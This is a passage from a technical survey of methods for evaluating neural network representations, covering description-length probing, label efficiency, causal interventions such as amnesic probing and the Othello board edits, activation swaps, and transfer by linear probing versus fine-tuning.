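| Activations | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags (kbits) | Code, random tags (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

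On ELMo's word vectors, the input to its first layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. Yet the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the word vectors with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten, but the code for the real tags was always shorter. Ranking ELMo's layers by code length also gave the same order for every random seed, while ranking them by accuracy did not.

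Part of the gap between real and random tags is unavoidable because each new word's random tag lengthens the code whatever the representation, so a comparison with an untrained network shows more about what ELMo learned. Voita and Titov made this comparison on a larger dataset by replacing the weights above the word vectors with random ones. Encoding parts of speech took 462 kbits with the word vectors, 294 with the random first layer and 192 with the trained first layer. Encoding types of phrase took 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kbits. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore explains much of the improvement for parts of speech but very little of it for phrases.

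They also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. It gave similar code lengths. For the model's first layer, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers with the real tags, and 272 and 260 with the random ones. So the labels that a probe could learn from few examples also needed only a small probe, which makes the choice of probe size less important. The online code is easier to compute and is still used. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), for example, applies it with random labels to a time-series model.

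### Choosing a target loss

Code length still depends on the size of the dataset. When Whitney and colleagues encoded parts of speech with 461 labels, the code was 12% shorter for ELMo's word vectors than for its first layer, but with 474,838 labels, it was 43% shorter for the first layer. If nobody can predict the labels perfectly, the code grows without limit as labels are added. Like accuracy, code length always ranks the representations, even when none has come close to solving the task.

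Whitney and colleagues avoid these problems by first choosing a loss ε that counts as success. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that brings the expected loss down to ε:

εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

Their surplus description length (SDL) adds up only the loss above ε:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

On the plot, εSC is the point where the curve meets a horizontal line at height ε, and SDL is the area between the curve and that line. If the loss never rises as data are added, neither number changes after the curve crosses the line. Before it crosses, the researcher can report only lower bounds. The table gives the results for ε = 0.1.

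| Task | Representation | εSC | SDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Photograph network | 3,395 | 261 |
| Digits | Pixels | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | > 31,936 | > 1,705 |
| Parts of speech | ELMo word vectors | > 474,838 | > 40,883 |
| Parts of speech | ELMo first layer | 237,967 | 2,765 |
| Parts of speech | ELMo second layer | 474,838 | 7,070 |

The sample complexities are coarse because each is the first dataset size tested at which the loss was low enough. With only 60 digits or 461 words, all six rows would contain lower bounds, a sign that it was too early to choose.

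Choosing ε means deciding what counts as having learned the task. If ε is below the lowest loss that any model could reach from the input, both measures are infinite for every representation. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its held-out loss as ε or, for a practical system, taking ε from the specification, such as 80% accuracy for an object detector. Both measures ignore improvements beyond ε, so a loose target can favor a representation that encodes a shortcut. For example, a representation that encoded only a place's country would need very few labels to meet a loose target for latitude but could never meet a strict one.

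### A worked example

Suppose that representation A improves quickly and then stops, while B starts worse but keeps improving:

L_A(n) = 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ n up to n = 10, and 0.5 after that;

L_B(n) = 1.4 − 0.3 log₁₀ n up to n = 10,000, and 0.2 after that.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at 100 labels | 0.5 | 0.8 | A |
| Code length at 100 labels | 52 | 93 | A |
| Loss at 10,000 labels | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |
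| Code length at 10,000 labels | 5,002 | 3,302 | B |
| εSC, ε = 0.3 | never | 4,642 | B |
| SDL, ε = 0.3 | infinite | 604 | B |
| εSC, ε = 0.6 | 7 | 465 | A |

The two losses are equal at 1,000 labels, but A has the shorter code until about 2,700 because the code length still includes B's high early losses. With ε = 0.3, B is better however much data the researcher has, although a researcher with fewer than 4,642 labels could establish only lower bounds for both. With ε = 0.6, A is better. The choice of ε therefore matters as much as dataset size did, but the researcher has to choose ε explicitly and can justify the choice based on the task.

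A related measure needs no target. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, consider the version of SDL that subtracts the lowest achievable loss from every term, and point out that researchers rarely know this loss and never have unlimited data. They subtract the test loss of the final trained model instead:

EDL = (online code length) − n · (final test loss).

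Researchers can compute this excess from ordinary training records, and it is never larger than that version of SDL. But it measures how much the predictor learned during training, not which representation is better. After 10,000 labels, the excess is about 2 for A and 1,302 for B. A's value is tiny because its predictor stopped learning at a poor loss, but a representation that made the task trivial would also have a tiny value. Random labels also give an excess near zero, because there is nothing general to learn from them.

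### Experiments on saved labels

Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) gave the classic demonstration in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They trained a network on all of ImageNet's training photographs without using the labels. Given part of a photograph, the network had to identify the representation of a nearby patch among those of random patches. They then trained classifiers on the network's representations with between 1% and 100% of the labels, and compared them with networks trained directly on pixels.

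With 1% of the labels, the classifier on the learned representation was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the network trained on pixels. The pixel network needed 5% of the labels to reach 50.6%. Accuracy with the learned representation was 81.2% using half of the labels, while the pixel network reached 80.2% using all of them. Hénaff and colleagues conclude that the representation reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

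The two systems also differed in size: one had over 500 million parameters and the other about 60 million. When Hénaff and colleagues trained the larger architecture on pixels with all the labels, it reached only 80.3%, so size does not explain the advantage with all the labels. A cleaner design keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the starting weights. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) does this for satellite radar images, with five runs at each label budget. To match randomly initialised networks trained on all the labels, pretrained networks needed 10–25% of the labels on two tasks and 25–50% on two others. In both studies, the researchers adjusted the pretrained weights while training on the labels, so the results reflect a good starting point as much as a fixed representation.

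Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, kept the representations frozen and measured much longer curves, with 32 to 1,000,000 labels on 20 language models. In one task, the probe had to tell true statements, such as which armed service a person had belonged to, from copies with a wrong answer. Their error is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order, so guessing gives 0.5. For a probe that reads all layers, they fitted the curve

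E(D) = F + (0.5 − F) · D₀ / (D + D₀),

where D is the number of labels, F is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and D₀ is the number of labels that covers half the distance from guessing to F. Across the Qwen2.5 models, D₀ fell from 8,200 at 0.5 billion parameters to 240 at 72 billion. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.056.

D₀ understates the difference because it measures when each model has covered half the distance to its own error floor, and the larger model's floor is much lower. Whitney and colleagues recommend comparing models at a common target error. For a target of 0.2, the fitted curves imply that the smallest model needs roughly 100,000 labels and the largest about 500. Larger models probably also encode more of the facts in question, so the saving need not come from a better-organised representation of truth.

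### What the label count depends on

All these numbers depend on the predictor. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Wu and Wei found that a linear probe on the last token was more accurate than the probe on all layers below about 9,100 labels, and less accurate above that. In the example with bit strings, the raw strings do better only because the learner uses Gaussian elimination. A neural probe trained in the usual way might never find the positions.

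*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) reduces the dependence on the choice of probe by using several probes at once. At each step of the online code, the method combines the probes' predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far and allowing the best probe to change as data accumulate. A simple probe can then get most of the weight early and a larger one later. The result still depends on which probes the researcher includes.

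Results also depend on how well the baselines are tuned and which tasks are chosen. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders reduce the number of labelled examples a probe needs. These networks rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. The team expected the features to help most when labels were scarce. They compared probes trained on these features with five standard kinds of probe trained on the original activations, all carefully tuned, on 113 tasks with 2 to 1,024 training examples. The feature-based probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to the standard probes did not improve average performance at any dataset size. A study with one favourable task and one weak baseline could easily have shown a gain,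 and even a fair comparison on one task does not establish whether the representation helps on others.

Finally, the count usually leaves out pretraining data. Hénaff and colleagues' network used "1% of the labels" but every image in the training set, and the ELMo model in Voita and Titov's control-task experiment had already been trained on 5.5 billion words. In the digit experiment, the photograph network needed only 3,395 labelled digits, but it had already been trained on a full dataset of labelled photographs. Someone choosing among existing networks can ignore the pretraining data, but a claim that one way of learning needs less data than another has to include it.

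## Altering activations to test whether the network uses what it encodes

Even a property that a probe can learn from very few labels may have no effect on a network's output. Each layer computes weighted sums of the activations it receives. If those sums give no weight to the direction that the probe reads, removing the property from the activations would not change the output. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers change the activations, which is called an intervention, and observe the effect on the output.

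### Properties a network does not need

Networks often encode information their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help with the task. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large random sample of all the pairs.

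They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% on the other. Results for singular and plural subjects were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the accuracies for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which an untrained network might match.

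A second experiment used an artificial task in which the network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes still detected it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well and encoded the c less accurately, so spare capacity probably explains some of what probes find.

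### Removing a property

One kind of intervention removes the property to test whether it is necessary, meaning that the network does worse without it. Suppose a linear probe reads a property along the direction w, scaled to length 1. The researcher runs the network up to the chosen layer and replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · w) w.

This sets the activations' position along w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. The remaining layers then run on h′, and the researcher compares the result with the original output.

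Almost any change to the activations can hurt the network's performance, so the researcher also needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. The result is evidence that the network needs the property only if removing the directions that encode it hurts performance more than the control does.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this approach on BERT, which predicts words from their context. In a procedure called iterative nullspace projection, they trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the version shown here, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

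| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing), % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal, % | After random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
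| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions when the word to be predicted was visible. When the researchers hid that word, removing phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing them from the middle layers lowered it most. Removing information from a layer tests only whether later layers use it, so the first result does not show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

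The errors support the view that removing the 12 tags targeted parts of speech. With the word hidden, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. Part-of-speech information helps more with determiners because there are only a handful of them to choose from, compared with thousands of nouns. In some sentences, BERT also replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

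Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the removal had destroyed other information. They attached the correct label to the altered activations and retrained the final word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the latter must also have removed other useful information. Attaching labels to the unaltered activations also raised accuracy by three to four points, which makes full recovery weaker evidence that nothing else was lost.

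### Removing too much

BERT has 768 activations per token at each layer, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment. For two of the three properties tested, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so by the method's own standard there was no evidence that BERT used either property.

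They then tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection takes the average activations for words with a given label, subtracts the average for all other words, and removes the resulting direction. This removes one direction per label, or 41 instead of 779 for grammatical relations. LEACE also removes few directions, but it chooses them so that provably no linear information about the label remains. The table gives the accuracy of BERT's word predictions, which was 94.1% before removal.

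| Method | What it removed | Grammatical relation | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | Property | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Nullspace projection | Random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | Property | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Mean projection | Random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | Property | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| LEACE | Random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

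With these methods, removing the property hurts performance more than the control does in every case, so BERT seems to use all three properties. But the effects are much smaller than the original study suggested. Removing the grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 87, so most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

### Removing too little

The opposite mistake is to remove only the direction that a probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example in which a network stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y from the second copy. If later layers use the first copy, the network's accuracy collapses even though y is still there. If they use the second, accuracy doesn't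 change even though the network needs y. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network needs the property.

A new probe trained on the altered activations can still recover the information that the alteration was meant to remove. Jiang tested this on small networks of five designs, trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), tracking the order of three objects through a series of shuffles, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction from the activations, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 networks.

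Like Elazar and colleagues, Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, up to 100 of the 128 available. On the parity and shuffling tasks, the loss from removing one direction had been at most 4.9%. Repeated removal eliminated 78% to 98% of the networks' accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. Someone who had stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks hardly used the property.

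The bracket task is harder to interpret because targeted removal always reached the limit of 100 directions, and removing 100 random directions was also destructive. A comparison at 32 directions is more informative. In the transformer, the type of network used for the Othello model and most language models, targeted removal eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random removal.

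One of the parity networks was an exception. It still solved the task perfectly after the removal of 23 directions, even though a new probe was then right only 51.4% of the time, with chance at 50%. Either the network did not need the parity at that layer, or it stored the parity in a form no linear probe could read. Linear removal cannot distinguish between these explanations. The removal was also incomplete in the larger pretrained networks Jiang tested, where new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

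Removing all linearly readable information about a property from one layer may not keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information this way from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had apparently recovered the property from information that remained in nonlinear form.

The layer where a probe reads a property most accurately may not be the layer where an intervention has the most effect. In a 12-layer Pythia model that Jiang trained on brackets, probes were most accurate at the last layer, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage when done four layers earlier. Readability and causal effect can also appear at different times during training.

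### Shifting the Othello board

Instead of removing a property, researchers can change its value. The simplest method adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the size and sign of the shift. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher checks whether the output changes to match the new value. This tests sufficiency, meaning whether changing the encoded property is enough to change the output in the expected way. The matched control is a shift of the same size in a random direction.

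The best-known experiments of this kind used the Othello network. Li and colleagues first used linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time on the trained network and at least 26.7% on an untrained one, so training the network seemed to have made little difference. But an MLP probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the trained network's seventh layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

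Because a nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, Li and colleagues made their edits by gradient descent, as follows:

1. They took a partly played game with board B and chose a new board B′ that differed in one square, for example with a white disc turned black.
2. At the fourth layer, they adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps, each of which made the probe's answer closer to B′:

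   h ← h − α ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h.

p(h) is the probe's prediction, L is its loss when B′ is treated as the correct answer, and α is the step size.
3. They ran the next layer and repeated the adjustment there, continuing through the eighth layer.
4. They counted the legal moves on B′, took that many of the network's top-scored moves, and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missed.

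The third step repeats the edit because later layers also draw on the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one example, the edited disc had returned to its original colour by the next layer, but it stayed changed after further edits.

The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against B′ without the edit, and 0.12 with it. Li and colleagues also tested boards that no legal game can produce, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network had never encountered these boards in training, so it could not have memorised which moves go with them.

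Nanda and colleagues then simplified both the probe and the edit. The accuracy of linear probes rose layer by layer from 90.9% to 99.6% with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never exceeded 75% with "black", "white" and "empty", where the answer also depends on whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by adding a single direction at each layer. The table shows their results and those of Li and colleagues.

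| Edit | Method | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a square, reachable board | Gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, unreachable board | Gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Turn over a disc | Adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Gradient descent | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Turn over a disc after move 30 | Adding a direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |
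| Undo a capture | Subtracting a direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move captured (last row). Subtracting the direction that encodes one disc's capture often made the network predict moves as if that disc had not been captured, though less reliably than editing the encoded board directly.

Turning over a disc is a more interesting test than erasing one, because the move list gives the occupied squares but not the discs' colours. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's first layer can compute the occupied squares by copying information about past moves.

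Both studies compared their edits with no edit, rather than with a random shift of the same size. The lack of a random comparison would be serious in a removal experiment, where any damage to the network looks like evidence that it used the removed information. It matters less here because a random shift might well make the network predict illegal moves, but would almost never make it predict exactly the legal moves for a chosen board.

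Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a particular move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the move fell. For the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. A second network, trained on games between human experts, also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

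### What the edits leave open

Changing the encoded board is enough to change the moves, but these edits don't show that the network needs the encoded board. Neither group removed it and used a new probe to confirm that it was gone.

The network may have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which applying the network's final step gave all the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game, most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so simpler clues may be enough, such as whether an empty square is next to the opponent's discs. Yet edits to the encoded board still worked in this part of the game, as the table shows. Nanda and colleagues suggest that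 the network uses several methods at once, perhaps making a rough guess in early layers and correcting it with the board later.

An edit may also change a model's output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 for interventions on a few directions. Such a pathway seems unlikely to explain the whole Othello result, since it would have to compute legal moves correctly for thousands of boards, but the edits alone cannot rule it out.

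In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99% accuracy on a measure they call unsupervised grounding, and learned very similar features of the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies had provided. The results make it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one network, but they are evidence only about what the models encode. Only interventions on each model could show that it uses these features.

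### A world model or a board code?

On a cautious reading, the Othello network encodes the board, and this encoding affects its moves. This meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned and causal world model, because disc colours are not easy to read from the move list and changing the encoded colours changes the output. Other researchers expect more from a world model, particularly a general rule for how each move changes the board.

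The edits support half of this stronger claim. The network can work out the legal moves from a board even when the board is impossible, so this part of the computation seems fairly general. The experiments provide much less evidence about how the network works out the board from the moves. They tested how changing the board affected the next prediction, but not whether the network would correctly update the edited board after another move.

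The network has eight layers, so it has to compute the board from the whole move list in a few steps. A person would start with the opening position and update it one move at a time, but Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take the network about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60.

The local rules that student researchers found in the network suggest how it does this. The neuron that assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the player who has just moved to A4 is right if that player already had a disc on D4 and the move captured B4 and C4. But the move might have captured discs only along a diagonal, in which case B4 could still belong to the other player. Other neurons then have to outweigh the mistake.

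Later layers can use the board representation whether many rules or one produced it, so the edits could succeed even if, as the students conjecture, the network has no crisp algorithm. The edits also don't show how well the network would handle unusual sequences of moves in which several local rules fail together.

Calling the board code a world model doesn't change what to expect from these edits, but it does suggest that the network would quickly learn related tasks or handle a move that nobody has made yet. Those predictions need their own tests, and existing results give reason for caution. Fine-tuning experiments on Othello suggest that the network mainly distinguishes boards by the moves they allow, and researchers have found that board probes in chess networks are nearly independent of move prediction.

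### Moving activations between inputs

The remaining intervention copies activations from one input's run into another's. The researcher runs the network on a source input and saves its activations at a chosen place, then runs it on a target input and substitutes the saved activations at the same place. If the output moves toward the answer for the source, the saved activations carry information that affects the answer.

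A swap does not require a probe, but it transfers everything the activations encode, not just the property of interest. The most important control is a swap from a source that has the same value of the property as the target but differs in other ways. If this swap has an equally large effect, the property is not responsible. Another control uses a source with a different value of the property but the same answer. This tests whether the swap merely makes that answer more likely. Finally, replacing the target's activations with an identical copy should change nothing.

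Swapping activations and removing directions from them can give opposite impressions of the same layer. In a pretrained network trained on the parity task, Jiang found that swapping the activations at one late layer restored 97.5% of the difference between the outputs for a correct and a corrupted input. But removing any single direction from that layer had almost no effect. The layer's activations were therefore sufficient to determine the answer, even though no single direction in them was necessary.

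In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) used swaps to test claims about attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token's activations to another's. Researchers often say a head performs a role if removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its original activations repairs the damage. Quirke asked whether the same activations would work in a different prompt.

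The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen, Quirke found five heads that mattered especially for adding and subtracting times. Setting their output to zero made the correct answer to those questions about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other types of question. Restoring just one of these heads while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. Probes could also read information about the task from the selected heads.

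These three tests might suggest that this head carries the instruction to add or subtract, but it carries more general information about the prompt. Quirke moved the head's activations from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt, which made the addition answer about 3.4 times more likely. As a control, Quirke moved activations from another subtraction prompt instead. This made the addition answer about 3.8 times more likely, so the effect didn't depend on the source prompt asking for addition.

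The other results were similar. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that repaired most of the damage when they were restored while the model processed the prompt. None passed the cross-prompt test. Some swaps had almost no effect, some moved the answer in the wrong direction, and others had no more effect than the controls. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

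A failed swap could also mean that the method is too weak to detect a real effect. To check this, Quirke took a direction known to represent a task and added it to Qwen's activations on a prompt that did not specify a task. The success rate rose from 27% to 80%. When the prompt specified a different task, adding the same direction never changed the answer. In a small network trained to add and subtract, a similar shift overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. However, only one of three training runs produced a network suitable for this test. The method can therefore detect some movable instructions, but nobody has shown that it would detect the kind these heads might carry.

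Quirke also tried shifting the activations of a whole layer. In Qwen, a probe could easily distinguish problems of the form (a + b) × c from those of the form (a − b) × c. Adding the direction for the other operation never produced that operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true success rate is unlikely to exceed about 11%. For one of the two operations, however, the shift hardly affected the output, so its failure is weaker evidence.

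The evidence for the Othello board code is stronger on this point. Nanda and colleagues learned their directions from one set of games, and adding them produced the right moves in 1,000 test cases. However, the Othello edits worked reliably only when the researchers changed several layers, because the network could otherwise recover the original board from earlier moves. Quirke's swaps, by contrast, changed only selected heads, and the words "add" or "subtract" remained in the target prompt for the rest of the model to use.

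## Testing whether representations transfer to new tasks

Researchers test whether a representation transfers by giving the network a new task and checking whether what it learned earlier improves its performance. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) lists three possible gains: better initial performance, faster learning, and better final performance. Pretraining can bring one of these gains without the others, so researchers who claim transfer have to say which one they mean.

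### Ways to reuse a network

A new task usually has different labels, so researchers remove the pretrained network's last layer and use the activations just below it, often called features. The main protocols differ in how much researchers then train.

| Protocol | What the researcher trains | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | One weighted sum of the frozen features per label | The features already separate the new labels |
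| Small readout | A small network on frozen activations, such as one attention layer | The information is present but may need combining |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, starting from their pretrained values | The pretrained weights are a good starting point |
| Few-shot use | Any of these parts, with only a handful of labelled examples | The representation saves labels at the start of the loss-data curve |
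| Zero-shot use | Nothing | Pretraining alone was enough for the task |

The linear classifier is a linear probe used to measure how useful the features are, rather than which properties they encode. Zero-shot use is the strictest test, but a model may fail it only because the information needs a trained readout. Fine-tuning is the least strict, because with enough data it can replace poor features.

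The test protocol can change which network looks best. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and reused them on 12 other image datasets. With frozen features and a linear classifier, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on the new datasets almost perfectly (r = 0.99). This held only when all the networks had the same training settings. Among publicly released networks, the correlation was low and not statistically significant.

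Kornblith and colleagues traced the difference to four common settings, including label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label. Together, the settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they worsened the frozen features by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. The settings made little difference with full fine-tuning.

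### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy than a linear classifier when the test data resemble the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that the linear classifier is often more accurate when the test data differ.

A small example with two-number inputs shows why. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained network's only feature is this sum. The network multiplies this feature by a final weight v to produce its output. In every training example for the new task, x₂ is 0.

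If the researcher trains only v, it settles at 1 and the network is right for all inputs. Fine-tuning also adjusts the feature. Starting from v = 0, gradient descent in very small steps raises both v and the feature's weight on x₁ until their product is 1. It never changes the weight on x₂, because x₂ is always 0 in training. The result is v ≈ 0.79 and a weight of about 1.27 on x₁, so the network computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. This fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0, because fine-tuning distorted a feature that was already correct.

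Kumar and colleagues prove a general result for linear networks. If the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the test inputs vary in directions absent from the training data, a linear classifier trained on those features does far better on the test inputs than fine-tuning, however early fine-tuning stops. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on data like the training data because it can correct them.

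The theory also suggests fixing this by training the linear classifier first and fine-tuning afterwards. In the example, v would already be 1, so fine-tuning would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on image classification. In one dataset, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, and the shifted test images showed brown bears and polar bears.

| Test data | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear classifier (%) | Linear classifier, then fine-tuning (%) |
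|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data (6 datasets) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted (10 datasets) | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning beat the linear classifier on only two of the shifted datasets, both of which closely copied the original data. The linear classifier's largest lead, 24 points, came on a dataset where models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning did worse there even on sketches, perhaps because the training set was small. Without this dataset, the linear classifier's average lead falls from 6.9 to 5.0 points.

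The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The larger change for familiar images fits the theory, but in the linear model features in unfamiliar directions do not move at all, so this kind of distortion may explain only part of the loss. The success of the two-step method, which changed the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, is better support.

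"Shifted" here means different from the labelled data. Kumar and colleagues assume that pretraining covered both kinds of image, so a high score on polar bears does not show that the representation works for kinds that were absent from pretraining.

### Training the same network from scratch

A pretrained network may do well on a new task because the task is easy or the architecture is good. To test for this, researchers train the same architecture on the new task from random weights. The comparison is fair only if they tune both networks equally well and train the randomly initialized one for long enough.

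He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, found that pretraining made a network learn a new task faster but did not improve its final score. The task was to find and label objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and networks were scored by average precision (0 to 100). After 180,000 training steps, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 40.3 and the same network trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. He et al. consider the longer schedule fair because the pretrained network had already gone through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs about a hundred times.

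They then reduced the number of COCO photographs. For the smaller sets, they chose the settings that suited the pretrained network and used them for both networks.

| Training photographs | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 photographs, separate tuning raised the score of the network trained from scratch to only 5.4. So the ImageNet representation improved the final result when labels were scarce, but the advantage was gone by 10,000 photographs. The threshold depends on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training photographs but fewer objects in each, the pretrained network still scored 82.7, compared with 77.6 for the network trained from scratch.

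Kornblith and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch to separate the effects of the pretrained weights and the architecture. Architectures that did well on ImageNet still tended to do better on the new datasets (r = 0.55), and the correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets. Some of the improvement that seemed to come from better features was therefore due to the architecture.

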